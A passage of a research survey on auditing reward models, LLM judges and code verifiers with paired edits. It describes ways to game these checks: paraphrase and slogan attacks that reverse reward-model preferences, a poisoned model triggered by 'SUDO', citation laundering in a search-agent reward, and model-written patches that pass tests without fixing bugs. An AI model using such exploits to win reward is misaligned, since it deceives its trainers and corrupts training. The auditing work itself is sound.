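The test statistic depends on the average drop in confidence, although they describe this as a test of the whole distribution. If an edit raised confidence on half the items and lowered it equally on the rest, the test would not detect the change.

Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models on RM-Bench items with ten kinds of edit, five to the prompt and five to the answers. They report in the text that 21 of the 26 failed on both groups of edits, but their detailed results for chat don't quite match this. In those results, 22 models had at least one statistically significant drop. Fifteen of them had drops for both groups of edits, and seven only for edits to the answers. The table counts the models with a significant drop for each edit.

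| Edit | Changed text | Models affected (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into another language | answers | 22 |
| Synonyms for key words | answers | 20 |
| Irrelevant web link | prompt | 13 |
| Irrelevant username | prompt | 12 |
| Typing errors | prompt | 11 |
| Translation, expansion and Markdown together | answers | 11 |
| Markdown structure | answers | 9 |
| Longer, more detailed version | answers | 4 |
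| Extra spaces around punctuation | prompt | 3 |
| Quotation marks and other emphasis | prompt | 2 |

The two most damaging edits are also among the hardest to make without changing the meaning. The wrong answer about Schrödinger's cat differs from the right one by a single technical term, and a careless synonym or translation could obscure that difference. Lower confidence from a reward model would then be justified. Some of the drops may therefore reflect invalid pairs, although this is unlikely to explain why an irrelevant web link affected half the models.

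The results also differ from RM-Bench's on which models do well. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has a hard accuracy of 86.5% on RM-Bench, had significant drops on six of the ten edits. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, which has a hard accuracy of 42.1%, had none. One possible reason is that if a model's confidence starts near 50% on most items, even a damaging edit can't lower its average confidence much.

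The same effect may explain why Zang and colleagues report that reward models are robust in maths and code but fragile in chat and safety. In the original RM-Bench results, the leading models scored closest to chance in maths and code. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B averaged 54.5% in code and 95.7% in safety, so its accuracy had much further to fall in safety.

They tested whether the audit predicts training results by choosing five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk. They trained two policies on each, one under normal conditions and one with perturbed prompts and answers. GPT-5 then compared each perturbed policy with its normal counterpart. The rank correlation between measured risk and the perturbed policy's win rate was −0.881, so perturbed policies tended to win less often when the reward model had higher measured risk.

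This is stronger evidence than the RM-Bench study's comparison of four reward models, because the researchers controlled the training conditions. But choosing models from the two extremes tends to raise a correlation, and the training used the same kinds of edit and the same chat dataset as the audit. Each policy also competed only against its own counterpart. The result suggests the audit predicts sensitivity to these edits, but doesn't show which reward model would train the best policy.

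### Searching for an edit that reverses the preference

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search for edits that reverse a particular reward model's preference, whereas the suites so far apply the same edits to every model. The search starts with a pair that the model ranks correctly and finds the five positions in each answer that most affect the difference in reward. GPT-4o rewrites the text at those positions while trying to preserve its meaning. The process repeats up to 15 times and stops if the preference reverses.

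A second method appends a slogan to each answer. The better answer might get "Warning: This response may be harmful or misleading", and the worse answer might get a statement that it is helpful and safe. The researchers tried up to five pairs of slogans on each item.

On Anthropic's harmlessness data, the paraphrase search reversed 41.0% of the correct preferences of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and the slogans reversed 36.0%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the paraphrase search reversed 63.1% and the slogans 85.0%. But the reward model originally preferred the answer labelled truthful in only 28.4% of the TruthfulQA pairs. The labels are also imperfect, because an automatic similarity measure decided which generated answers counted as wrong.

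These percentages are worst cases, so they aren't comparable with the average losses in reWordBench. A search with 15 attempts will find weaknesses that a single random paraphrase would usually miss, which makes it closer to what a policy does in training. It is also more likely to find a rewrite that changes the quality of the answer. In one published example, a gentle reply about drinking to relieve stress became a breezier one that began "Wow", which a person might reasonably like less.

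The study also included a reward model that other researchers had poisoned during training. Inserting the word "SUDO" in the prompt reversed 92.5% of its correct preferences on the harmlessness data. A suite of ordinary edits would almost certainly miss this fault, because it appears only when the trigger is present.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find out what changes inside the reward models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once. On the Skywork model, a classifier using these features distinguished reversed paraphrase pairs from the original pairs with 94.6% accuracy. A classifier using the raw activity was 50.9% accurate, about the same as guessing.

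Part of this success probably came from recognizing GPT-4o's writing, since accuracy fell to 72.5% when Claude wrote the paraphrases. The comparison was also between reversed pairs and unedited ones, so the classifier could score well by detecting paraphrased text in general. A comparison with paraphrases that did *not* reverse the preference would show whether it was detecting the reversal or only the paraphrasing.

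*Preference Instability in Reward Models* also tests two repairs that leave the reward model unchanged. One suppresses features that the edits activate unusually strongly, and the other learns a correction to add to the reward. On the Skywork model and the harmlessness data, the learned correction restored 81.3% of the preferences that slogans had reversed, but only 20.5% of those that paraphrases had. For the poisoned model, suppressing 200 random features worked almost as well against paraphrases (34.8%) as suppressing the 200 selected ones (35.4%). The features seem to capture added slogans much better than changes in wording.

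### Which suites test for defects?

Of these four suites, only RM-Bench directly tests whether a reward model detects wrong answers, and only its chat questions use planted errors. The other three start with a preference and test whether it holds after an edit that shouldn't change it. Their items contain a better and a worse answer, but the edits add no new fault.

A reward model that gave every answer the same score would therefore do well on these tests, as it would on any suite containing only invariance pairs. Reward Auditor would find no drop in confidence, and reWordBench would show no loss of accuracy. The search for reversals would have no pairs to test, because it considers only those that the model first ranks correctly. Wu and colleagues guard against this by reporting accuracy on the transformed items as well as the loss of accuracy.

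RM-Bench doesn't sort its chat errors by type, so its score wouldn't reveal whether a reward model catches wrong dates but misses invented sources. It also never compares a right answer with the same answer in another style, which would measure the style bonus directly. It measures the bonus only indirectly, by how often style changes which answer wins.

The four suites show that style and wording can affect reward models' scores. They provide much less evidence about which factual or logical errors a reward model would fail to penalize in a policy's answers. No suite tests both a known, planted fault and a harmless edit on the same answer and reports both results by type.

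### The goblin habit at OpenAI

The reward that encouraged mentions of goblins in OpenAI's models, described earlier, shows how a small preference can last. OpenAI first investigated after the launch of GPT-5.1, when ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming then. After GPT-5.4, the company found that the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

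That concentration suggested that the reward used to train the personality was responsible, and OpenAI confirmed this by comparing outputs. The reward scored outputs with the two words higher in about three-quarters of the datasets, while a reward unaffected by the words would be expected to do so in about half.

The habit didn't stop as soon as OpenAI removed its cause. Some of the model's outputs had become examples for later supervised training, so the words could spread without further reward. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. That model never offered the "Nerdy" personality, yet it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the goblin mentions. When OpenAI searched the training data, it also found similar habits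 involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

An invariance pair could have exposed the preference before training. A tester would replace "a little goblin in the code" with "a little glitch in the code" in a playful answer and check whether the reward changed. But the tester would first have had to think of checking for goblins. The expected result isn't obvious either, because the reward was supposed to favour playful language, and one goblin in one answer may be charming. The fault was the repetition across millions of answers, which a test that scores one pair at a time can't detect.

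## What have pair tests found in language models used as judges?

In 2024, pair tests showed that the best LLM judges missed about half of the faults planted in answers. Newer judges catch most clear errors when they have the evidence to check them, but they still miss subtler changes, such as a deleted "may". No judge can reliably catch an error if the prompt lacks the information that would reveal it. Most judges can also explain their scores, which gives an auditor much more information about why a fault did not lower the score than a reward model's single number does.

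### FBI and the judges of 2024

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) introduces FBI, a suite of 2,400 edited answers. GPT-4 Turbo answered prompts that called for long-form writing, facts, instruction following or reasoning, and then inserted faults of 22 types into the answers. Graduate students compared each faulty answer with the original and accepted the fault only if it deserved a lower score, which produced 1,884 defect pairs. The other 516 edits are harmless and form invariance pairs. Some are attempted faults that the students judged harmless, and the rest are paraphrases by Gemini 1.5 Pro, of which people checked only a sample.

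The five judges tested missed more than half of the faults on average. When asked for a score and an explanation, GPT-4 Turbo missed 48% and Claude 3 Opus missed 69%. Results varied widely by type of fault. GPT-4 Turbo lowered its score for 90% of the answers with an incoherent passage and 77% of those with a calculation error, but for only 49% of those with a wrong name and 36% of those missing a key fact. It also lowered its score for 25% of the answers that put events in the wrong order, 20% of those with spelling mistakes, and 15% of those that made a false assumption about the request.

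Doddapaneni and colleagues also compared several ways of using a judge. In single-answer scoring, the judge saw one answer at a time. In pairwise judging, it saw both the sound and the flawed answer and had to choose the sound one in both orders. In reference-based judging, it scored one answer with the original sound answer beside it, and any score below full marks counted as a detection. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's results, with overall rates calculated from the published counts.

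| Method | Faults detected | Harmless edits that changed the result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, with an explanation | 52% | 29% | 23 points |
| Single answer, with a rubric | 33% | 4% | 29 points |
| Pairwise, with a criterion and rules | 50% | 28% | 22 points |
| Single answer, with a reference | 79% | 37% | 42 points |

Simpler prompts detected more faults in single answers than the rubric did, and Doddapaneni and colleagues concluded that they work better. But the rubric also cut false alarms from 29% to 4%, so it separated faulty answers from harmless edits slightly better. These differences are rough because the suite doesn't match each harmless edit to a fault. The rubric prompt's three-point scale probably caused some ties, though a five-point scale helped only slightly.

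The reference gave the judge an unusual advantage because the faulty answer had been made from it, so the judge only had to spot the difference. Even so, GPT-4 Turbo gave full marks to 47 of 71 answers with events in the wrong order and 36 of 69 with a key fact missing. Llama 3 70B was too strict. It gave full marks to at most 5% of the faulty answers in each of the four task groups, but also to only 13% of the harmless edits. A test with only defect pairs would have missed this and made it look like an excellent judge.

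In pairwise judging, when the fault was a false assumption about the request, GPT-4 Turbo chose the faulty answer in both presentation orders for 65 of 81 pairs. It may have treated the assumption as useful extra detail. This failure is worse than a tie because a policy trained on those choices would learn to make such assumptions.

In some misses, the judge's explanation reported a mistake even though the score stayed the same. This happened in 140 of GPT-4 Turbo's 904 misses with the first method, and in 111 of 356 missed factual faults when the prompt told the judge to score one specified quality, such as freedom from made-up facts. GPT-3.5 Turbo checked the explanations for *any* reported mistake, so these counts probably include some complaints about something other than the planted fault.

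### What newer judges notice

Judges now do much better on broken code. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026), planting a bug lowered four judges' estimated probability that a program was correct by 0.49 to 0.69 on average, while edits that didn't change the program's behaviour lowered it by only 0.004 to 0.092. The judges still differed on the subtlest bug, a number type too small for large values, which lowered Gemini's estimate by 0.22 and the others' by 0.40 to 0.45. They differed even more on harmless edits, with Claude reacting to 1 of 129 and DeepSeek to 27 of 180.

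Overclaiming is harder for language-model judges to detect. The seven judges in the study by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, missed most of the edits that should have changed their verdicts. Applying a result to a new field and strengthening a word such as "some" to "all" each changed 44.5% of verdicts. Adding an intensifier such as "substantially" changed 23.5%, and deleting a hedge changed 21.0%. All seven judges were better at detecting edits that broadened a claim than edits that made it sound more certain.

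Chen and colleagues' strict limit on false alarms lowers detection, but it applied to both kinds of overclaiming, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. The study also doesn't show how these judges respond to length. The researchers excluded the lengthened versions because human annotators disagreed too often about whether those versions were harmless.

### The Judge Reliability Harness

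Dev and colleagues at the research organization RAND built an open-source tool that generates tests for any judge and dataset. A language model writes the edits, a second model can check them, and a person can accept, correct or reject each one. The tests are the same for every judge, whereas Ludwick and Hsiao's generator tailors its tests to each judge's criteria.

Dev and colleagues tried the tool on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, using three benchmarks. In FORTRESS and HarmBench, the judges give a yes-or-no verdict on misuse or harmful content. In PERSUADE, they score student essays from 1 to 6. The table shows how often a judge's result matched the expected one, averaged over the four judges.

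| Test | Edit | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | none; the judge sees identical copies | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Format (three tests) | blank lines, extra spaces or indentation | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Paraphrase | new wording, same meaning | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Verbosity, longer | more explanation, same content | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Verbosity, shorter | fewer words, same content | 73% | – | 48% |
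| Label flip | a rewrite that reverses the correct verdict | 50% | 63% | – |

Only the label flip is a defect test. The format, paraphrase and verbosity tests check invariance.

The repeatability row casts doubt on Dev and colleagues' conclusion that layout changes cause more trouble than paraphrases. On PERSUADE, the judges gave the expected score to only 38% of unedited essays, so rates of 35% to 53% after layout changes don't show that layout affected them. The tool compares each result with the expected label, which mixes a judge's reaction to the edit with its ordinary mistakes. Comparing each result with the same judge's score for the unedited answer would separate the two. *JudgeSense* (2026) notes a similar need to separate noise from real effects in tests that reword a judge's instructions.

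The layout effect may be real on HarmBench, where accuracy was 6 to 18 points lower when the layout changed than on identical copies. But each test used only about ten samples from each benchmark, so one answer can move a judge's result by about ten points.

An accuracy of 50% on yes-or-no verdicts is no better than a coin toss, but the poor label-flip results need careful reading because some of the edits may have failed. The editing model was GPT-4o mini, and safety training makes models less likely to write harmful text. In the tool's separate test on AI agent records, people had to repair 14 of the 16 records in which GPT-4o had tried to insert violations, compared with 2 of the 16 it had tried to correct. Dev and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the editor's safety training. They judged the FORTRESS and HarmBench edits good enough to use without changes.

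### Planting the fault in the source

An error inserted into a finished answer can look out of place. *Eval-Pair Matrix* avoids this by changing the source passages before a model writes the answer. A language model picks one fact and alters it in every passage that states it. Another model answers a question from the altered passages, and a judge then checks the answer against the original passages.

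In one example, the original passage says that attendance at women's professional basketball games in the US rose by 48%, and the altered passage says 35%. The answer repeats 35% in a fluent paragraph, and its style gives no sign that the figure was planted. The tester can't control what the answer says, however. Only 437 of the 897 answers simply adopted the false fact. Most of the rest left it out, failed to answer the question or said that the evidence was insufficient. The sound and faulty answers also differ in wording, so they aren't minimal pairs, although the two versions of the source nearly are.

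GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each wrote answers and judged all three models' answers. On the 275 sets of passages that passed every check, the judges flagged 84.6% of the answers that adopted the false fact but only 66.7% of those that gave both the true and false versions, perhaps because the true version made the answer look reliable. They flagged none of the 42 cases in which the answering model ignored the altered passage and gave the true fact.

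When the judges reported an error, they cited one of the altered passages at least 94% of the time, which is good evidence that they usually found the planted fault. They were about as likely to catch it in their own model's answers as in the other models' answers. A person reviewed nine of the apparent misses and upheld six, so the true detection rate may be slightly higher than 84.6%.

### What the judge cannot see

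The judges in *Eval-Pair Matrix* had the original passages, but many judges in practical use don't. Suppose a judge sees the answer "The train arrives at 15:45" without the question. The answer is right if the journey takes 95 minutes and wrong if it takes 85, and the judge receives identical text in both cases. If it flags this text with probability $q$, it catches the faulty case with probability $q$ and passes the sound one with probability $1-q$. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, is:

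$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,q + (1-q)\,] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

This is chance level, and improving the judge cannot raise it. With real facts, a judge may know the answer from training, so the limit is less strict. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much this knowledge helps.

In one case, a user asked what adding a storey to a home typically costs. The assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't give enough information. In three separate runs, a judge given only this reply found no fault with it. When the judge was also given the passages, it pointed out that one listed a price range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

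Kumar and colleagues gave 1,100 claims to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, first alone and then with the source document. Human labels showed which claims the documents supported. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The worst judge with the source beat the best judge without it by about 19 points. Adding the source made far more difference than changing the judge, even though the most expensive judge costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Three judges are too few, however, to show that no model could do better without the source.

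A suite containing only defect pairs could miss the benefit of giving the judge the source article, because it wouldn't measure how often the judge flags correct sentences. On a set of news summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 93% of false sentences and 80% of correct ones without the article. With the article, it flagged 84% of false sentences and 31% of correct ones.

Which added material helps also depends on the task. Adding a correct, human-written summary to the article raised the false-alarm rate from 31% back to 70%. Kumar and colleagues think the judge treated true statements as unsupported when the reference summary omitted them. This may help explain why the judges in FBI marked down so many harmless paraphrases when they had a reference. On questions with a single right answer, a reference gave a balanced accuracy of 0.919, compared with 0.852 for the supporting text and 0.645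 for neither. The result for summaries comes from one judge and one dataset, though it held up in two further runs.

Feedback from a judge that lacks the evidence can make answers worse. In another experiment by Kumar and colleagues, models revised their answers using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions, and the share of requirements the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. When the models were told to revise without any feedback, the share rose to 87%.

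### Three causes of a missed defect

A judge that gives 15:35 the same score as 15:45 may have missed the defect for one of three reasons, each with its own test and remedy.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge lacked the evidence. | Add the source and run the pair again. | The faulty answer now scores lower. | Put the source in the prompt. |
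| The judge did not notice the fault. | With the source present, read the explanation, then ask about the altered detail directly. | The explanation never mentions the fault, but the judge finds it when asked. | Use a stronger judge or ask narrower questions. |
| The judge noticed the fault but did not count it. | With the source present, look for the planted fault in the explanation. | The explanation names the fault, but the score does not fall. | State how much such a fault should cost. |

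The evidence test comes first because a judge can't detect an error that its input doesn't reveal. The test needs a control, since extra text can make a judge report more errors, real or not. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a source from a different question, it found 76% of the marked errors, up from 61% with no source, but its false complaints also rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The right source raised detection to 92% and reduced false complaints to 7.5. An auditor should therefore also test the judge on the sound answer and with an irrelevant source of similar length.

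If the judge still gets the pair wrong when it has the source, the next step is to check its explanation. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives a prompt for having a second model decide whether a judge's explanation supports its verdict or score. For a defect pair, the explanation must also identify the planted fault.

Recent judges still detect errors without lowering their scores enough. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes two cases in which a judge identified the key error in a student's mathematical solution but gave too high a mark. Dev and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning often disagreed with its score when it judged records of AI agents, so they replaced it with Claude Opus 4.5 for that test. Better error detection wouldn't fix such cases, because the judge has already found the error.

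An explanation that doesn't mention the fault is harder to interpret, because the judge may have missed the fault or may have noticed something but had no suitable way to report it. Shah and colleagues, whose test of outdated internet standards appeared earlier, found examples of both. They gave judges the text of an old standard and its replacement, then added a line from an official-looking record. In 24 cases, the record wrongly listed the old standard as still in force, and the table shows how many of these faults each judge caught.

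| Judge | Texts only | With the wrong record line | With a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The judges had both texts throughout, so missing evidence can't explain the drop. Nearly all the new misses came with no objection, so it looks like the judges didn't detect the faults. Shah and colleagues then let the judges report that the record conflicted with the texts. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 faults, which suggests that it had often detected the conflict and passed the answer anyway. The other judges used the option at most three times, so they may have relied on the record without checking the texts against it.

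The warning in the last column brought back false alarms as well as detections. The suite includes 48 correct answers that cite an older standard which a newer one has updated but not replaced, and the record correctly listed the older standard as still in force. GPT-5.5 and Gemini flagged none of these answers when given the record without the warning. With the warning, they flagged 8 and 6 respectively, the same numbers as when they had no record. The warning seems to have made them ignore the record rather than weigh it against the texts.

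## What have pair tests found in rewards computed by code?

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi found that reward programs that compare an answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while unit tests mostly err by accepting faulty programs. When a reward adds up several terms, a penalty meant to stop one kind of cheating can make another kind increase the total reward. Pair tests can measure these errors precisely, since the tester can edit a structured record and recompute every term.

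### Exact edits to a search agent's log

The log of a search agent (a model that looks things up before answering) is easier to edit cleanly than prose. It lists the searches, the passages they returned, the final answer and the ID of each passage the answer cites, so a program can replace one ID without changing anything else.

*HERALD* uses such edits to audit this reward:

$$R_0 = (1.15q + 1.05e + 0.30k) - (0.80v + 0.55h + 0.04s + 0.004n)$$

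The terms in the first bracket raise the reward. They are answer quality ($q$), how well the evidence supports the answer ($e$) and correct output format ($k$). The terms in the second bracket lower it, including invalid actions ($v$), search cost ($s$) and length ($n$). $h$ is the share of seven warning flags that the run triggers. One flag marks a citation to a passage the agent never retrieved, but triggering it alone lowers the reward by only 0.55/7, or about 0.08 points.

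The audit makes three edits, each of which breaks the rule that an agent may cite only what it has retrieved:

- It deletes all the searches and keeps the answer and citations.
- It replaces a citation with an ID that doesn't exist.
- It replaces a citation with a real passage that the agent never retrieved, which *HERALD* calls citation laundering.

The researchers applied these edits to logged runs on 593 questions and kept only the cases where the edit introduced its intended violation and no other. The reward fails a pair if the edited run scores at least as high as the original.

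A reward for correct answers alone failed every time on all three edits. When a penalty for searching was subtracted from it, deletion raised the reward. The base reward $R_0$ rejected every deletion and every invented citation, but not every laundered citation. For each question, a program proposed up to eight real passages that shared words with the question and answer. The reward failed on 4.30% of questions with the program's first choice, which needs no reference answers or other labels, and on 6.66% with whichever passage scored highest.

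The second figure depends on how many candidates the tester tries. With another way of ranking passages, the worst-case failure rate rose from 4.38% with one candidate to 13.74% with sixteen.

The repair subtracts another 1.2 points when an answer cites an unretrieved passage. With this penalty alone, the reward failed on none of the 593 questions, which puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at 0.50%. The researchers also tried every combination of three extra penalties, one for each kind of violation. Every combination that included the unretrieved-passage penalty had no failures, while the rest still had a 6.66% failure rate.

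The size of the penalty matters too. Laundering gained at most 0.814 points under $R_0$, so a penalty of 1.2 outweighs the gain in every pair tested. A penalty half as large still left failures on 3.2% of questions. The repair also worked on logged runs from four models, where the base reward's worst-case failure rates ranged from 10.57% to 19.60%.

### Why more penalties made the reward worse

A stricter version of the reward added penalties for repeating a search, searching too much, giving no citation, and citing a passage outside the benchmark's list of supporting passages. It included the check that had worked when used alone, but it still failed on 3.37% of questions in the worst case.

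The reason is that an edit can remove a penalty as well as add one. Let the gain $G$ be the edited run's score minus the original's, which is the margin with its sign reversed. If penalty $j$ has weight $\lambda_j$, and $f_j$ is 1 when the penalty applies and 0 when it doesn't, then:

$$G_{\text{new}} = G_0 - \sum_j \lambda_j \left[ f_j(\text{edited}) - f_j(\text{original}) \right]$$

The bracket is 1 when an edit triggers a penalty, which lowers the gain by $\lambda_j$, and −1 when an edit removes one, which raises the gain by $\lambda_j$. In one logged run, the original cited a passage that wasn't on the benchmark's list, and the edit replaced that passage with an unretrieved one that satisfied the list check.

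| Reward | Change in gain | Gain from laundering |
|---|---|---|
| Base reward | – | +0.814 |
| With the penalty for unretrieved citations | −1.2 | −0.386 |
| With the list penalty as well | +0.8 | +0.414 |

Switching off the list penalty therefore offset most of the score lost by cheating. Among originals that already carried this penalty, the strict reward failed on 13.92% in the worst case, compared with 0.22% of the others. Adding a penalty can help an edit if the edit switches that penalty off.

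The list check was also a poor measure of good behaviour, because the benchmark's list doesn't include every passage that could support an answer. About a quarter of the runs that followed the basic search and citation rules received some penalty from the strict reward. A suite built only from originals with no penalties would have missed nearly all of these failures, although it is normally safer to build defect pairs from sound originals.

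### Did the repair improve training?

The researchers then trained two policies, one with the extra check and one without. The training runs were otherwise identical, with the same starting model, questions, random seed and budget of 5 million generated tokens. The table shows how the policy trained with the check compared with the other on 768 new questions, 256 from each of three benchmarks.

| Measure | Difference in percentage points | 95% interval |
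|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct answers | +1.43 | −0.39 to +3.26 |
| Citation precision | +2.02 | +0.46 to +3.56 |
| Supporting passages found | +1.46 | +0.33 to +2.64 |
| Unsupported citations | −1.69 | −3.39 to −0.13 |

The researchers had required strong evidence that the new policy's accuracy was no more than 2 points worse on any benchmark. It met this standard on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA but not on MuSiQue. Laundering edits to its runs succeeded less often on two of the benchmarks. But the new policy cited unretrieved passages in 7 of 3,840 unedited test runs, while the policy trained without the check never did.

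Only 18 of the 58,368 training attempts triggered the check. They fell into seven of the 7,296 groups within which GRPO compares attempts, and in two of those seven the penalty had no effect on the normalized rewards. *HERALD* explains that subtracting the group's average removes a penalty that every attempt shares. That can't explain both groups, because two full groups of eight would account for 16 of the 18 attempts and leave only two for the other five groups. Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel a penalty, for example when the penalized attempt already had the lowest reward and the rest were tied.

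So the check affected five groups over the entire training run, and the researchers trained only one policy with each reward. The citations could easily have improved because of ordinary variation between training runs. The audit is much stronger evidence that the repair fixed the reward than that it improved the policy.

### Changes nobody asked for

Exact edits also work on agents that operate software. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) edited correct runs from AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena, a benchmark that uses the business software ServiceNow. Some edited runs left out work or entered a wrong value, while others completed the whole task and then changed something extra.

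AppWorld's tests rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work. WorkArena's verifier rejected 84 of 93, and in the other nine the omission was harmless because the field already held the right value. Runs with extra changes could still pass. In one AppWorld task, the agent must request money from three coworkers who haven't paid for dinner. A run that sent one of the requests twice passed because the tests matched requests to coworkers without checking the number of requests.

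Repeating the last action changed the stored data in five of the 16 AppWorld task templates, and the tests missed the change in two of those five. Adding a count to the tests for those two templates made them reject all six duplicates and still pass the six correct runs. WorkArena uses a script in the web page to check for extra changes, but submitting the form usually seems to erase the script's record. When the verifier ran once after submission, it passed all 36 valid test runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field.

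Abrich designed the edits after reading the verifiers' code, so the counts show that the gaps exist but not how common they are. But agents do repeat actions. In AppWorld's published baseline, 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request sent the same call twice, although all 29 failed the task anyway.

### Correct answers rejected over a full stop

For maths answers, a program can generate invariance pairs whose correct verdict is known in advance. Adding a space or writing a fraction in another standard form can't make a correct answer wrong, so nobody has to check the label. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) applied 43 kinds of edit to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifiers. Most of the edits preserved the meaning, and some changed it.

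Two of the verifiers were the same open-source library, math-verify, run with different settings. The third tidies the text of both answers and compares them. The fourth, a cascade, compares the text first, then the numerical values, then the algebra. Xin scored each verifier only on the types of answer it is meant to handle.

| Verifier | Correct rewrites accepted | Rewrites that got a verdict | Accepted among those |
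|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| math-verify, LaTeX setting (default) | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| math-verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

The two math-verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so a model's reported score can depend heavily on a setting that papers rarely mention. The cascade never rejected a correct rewrite but crashed on about one in eight. If the training code gives zero reward after a crash, the policy gets the same reward as it would for a rejected answer, but the developer needs to fix the parser, not the comparison.

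How often each verifier fails depends on the type of answer. The LaTeX setting of math-verify rejected 37.2% of rewrites that changed only spacing or punctuation and 37.5% of rewritten sets, but just 0.2% of rewritten square roots. For example, it accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. The text comparison had nearly the opposite pattern, rejecting 4.4% of spacing and punctuation rewrites and 35.1% of rewritten square roots.

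Changes to spacing and punctuation caused 93.0% of math-verify's failures in the LaTeX setting, and Xin concludes that they are its main problem. But they also made up half of the rewrites it was scored on. Set rewrites failed at just as high a rate, but contributed little to the total because there were only 634 of them.

Defect pairs exposed a fault in the cascade that its perfect record on correct rewrites had hidden. It accepts a number if:

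$$|\text{answer} - \text{reference}| \le 10^{-4} \times |\text{reference}|$$

For a reference of 9,999, the cascade permits an error of just under 1, so it rejects 10,000. For a reference of 10,000, it permits an error of exactly 1, so it accepts 10,001. In the audit, the cascade rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more. Its overall acceptance rate of 16.0% is therefore just the share of off-by-one answers in the suite with references of at least 10,000. The other three verifiers accepted no off-by-one answers.

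Models don't produce all these forms equally often, so the audit can't show how many real answers a verifier would wrongly reject. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined models' responses to a large set of maths problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, 38.5% of the 226,000 responses that the verifier rejected were correct, and it most often rejected these because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Repairing those errors raised the trained policy's score from 51.82 to 54.46.

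### Unit tests that pass faulty programs

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the output, so it can't detect a fault that appears only on other inputs. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro saw the basic tests for each problem and had one attempt to write a faulty solution that would pass them. It succeeded on 87.8% of the problems in HumanEval and 79.1% of those in MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. When it couldn't see the tests, it succeeded on only 12.2% of the HumanEval problems.

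Another 65 programs passed even the larger EvalPlus tests that confirmed those faults, but a manual review found real bugs in 49 of them. One problem requires counting how many times one string appears in another, and no test in either set uses an empty string.

Tests for larger software have gaps too. In *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, the original tests caught 61.08% of 1,688 faulty solutions. Adding about 750 tests raised this to 95.97%. The researchers had used the same faulty solutions to find gaps in the original tests, so the improvement on new faults may be smaller.

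Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had language models write patches that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified without fixing the bug. In 22.4% of 49 tasks, the tests accepted a patch from Claude Sonnet 4 that behaved differently from the reference fix. The rate was 57.8% with Claude Sonnet 5.5, so it depends on the model writing the patches as well as on the tests. These rates include differences that may be harmless. Counting only differences on cases that the bug report describes lowers them to 8.2% and 21.8%.

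Comparing each patch with the reference fix was essential. When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the reference fix, 31% of its supposed cheats that passed the tests matched that fix, perhaps because the shortest way to pass the tests for a small bug is to fix it.

Wrong patches have also reached training data. Rajan checked 873 patches from a dataset used to train an open coding model. The dataset included only patches that passed their tests. Of the 873, 19.4% gave a different result from the reference fix on a case described in the task. A language model reviewed those patches and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. One of them had added an exception for the exact path that the test checked.

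Writing more tests can introduce the opposite error, where correct programs are rejected. A language model wrote 105 new tests that ran properly, but 65 of them failed on the reference fix. A policy trained with those 65 tests would lose reward for a correct patch. A new test is useful only if the faulty program fails it and the correct one passes.

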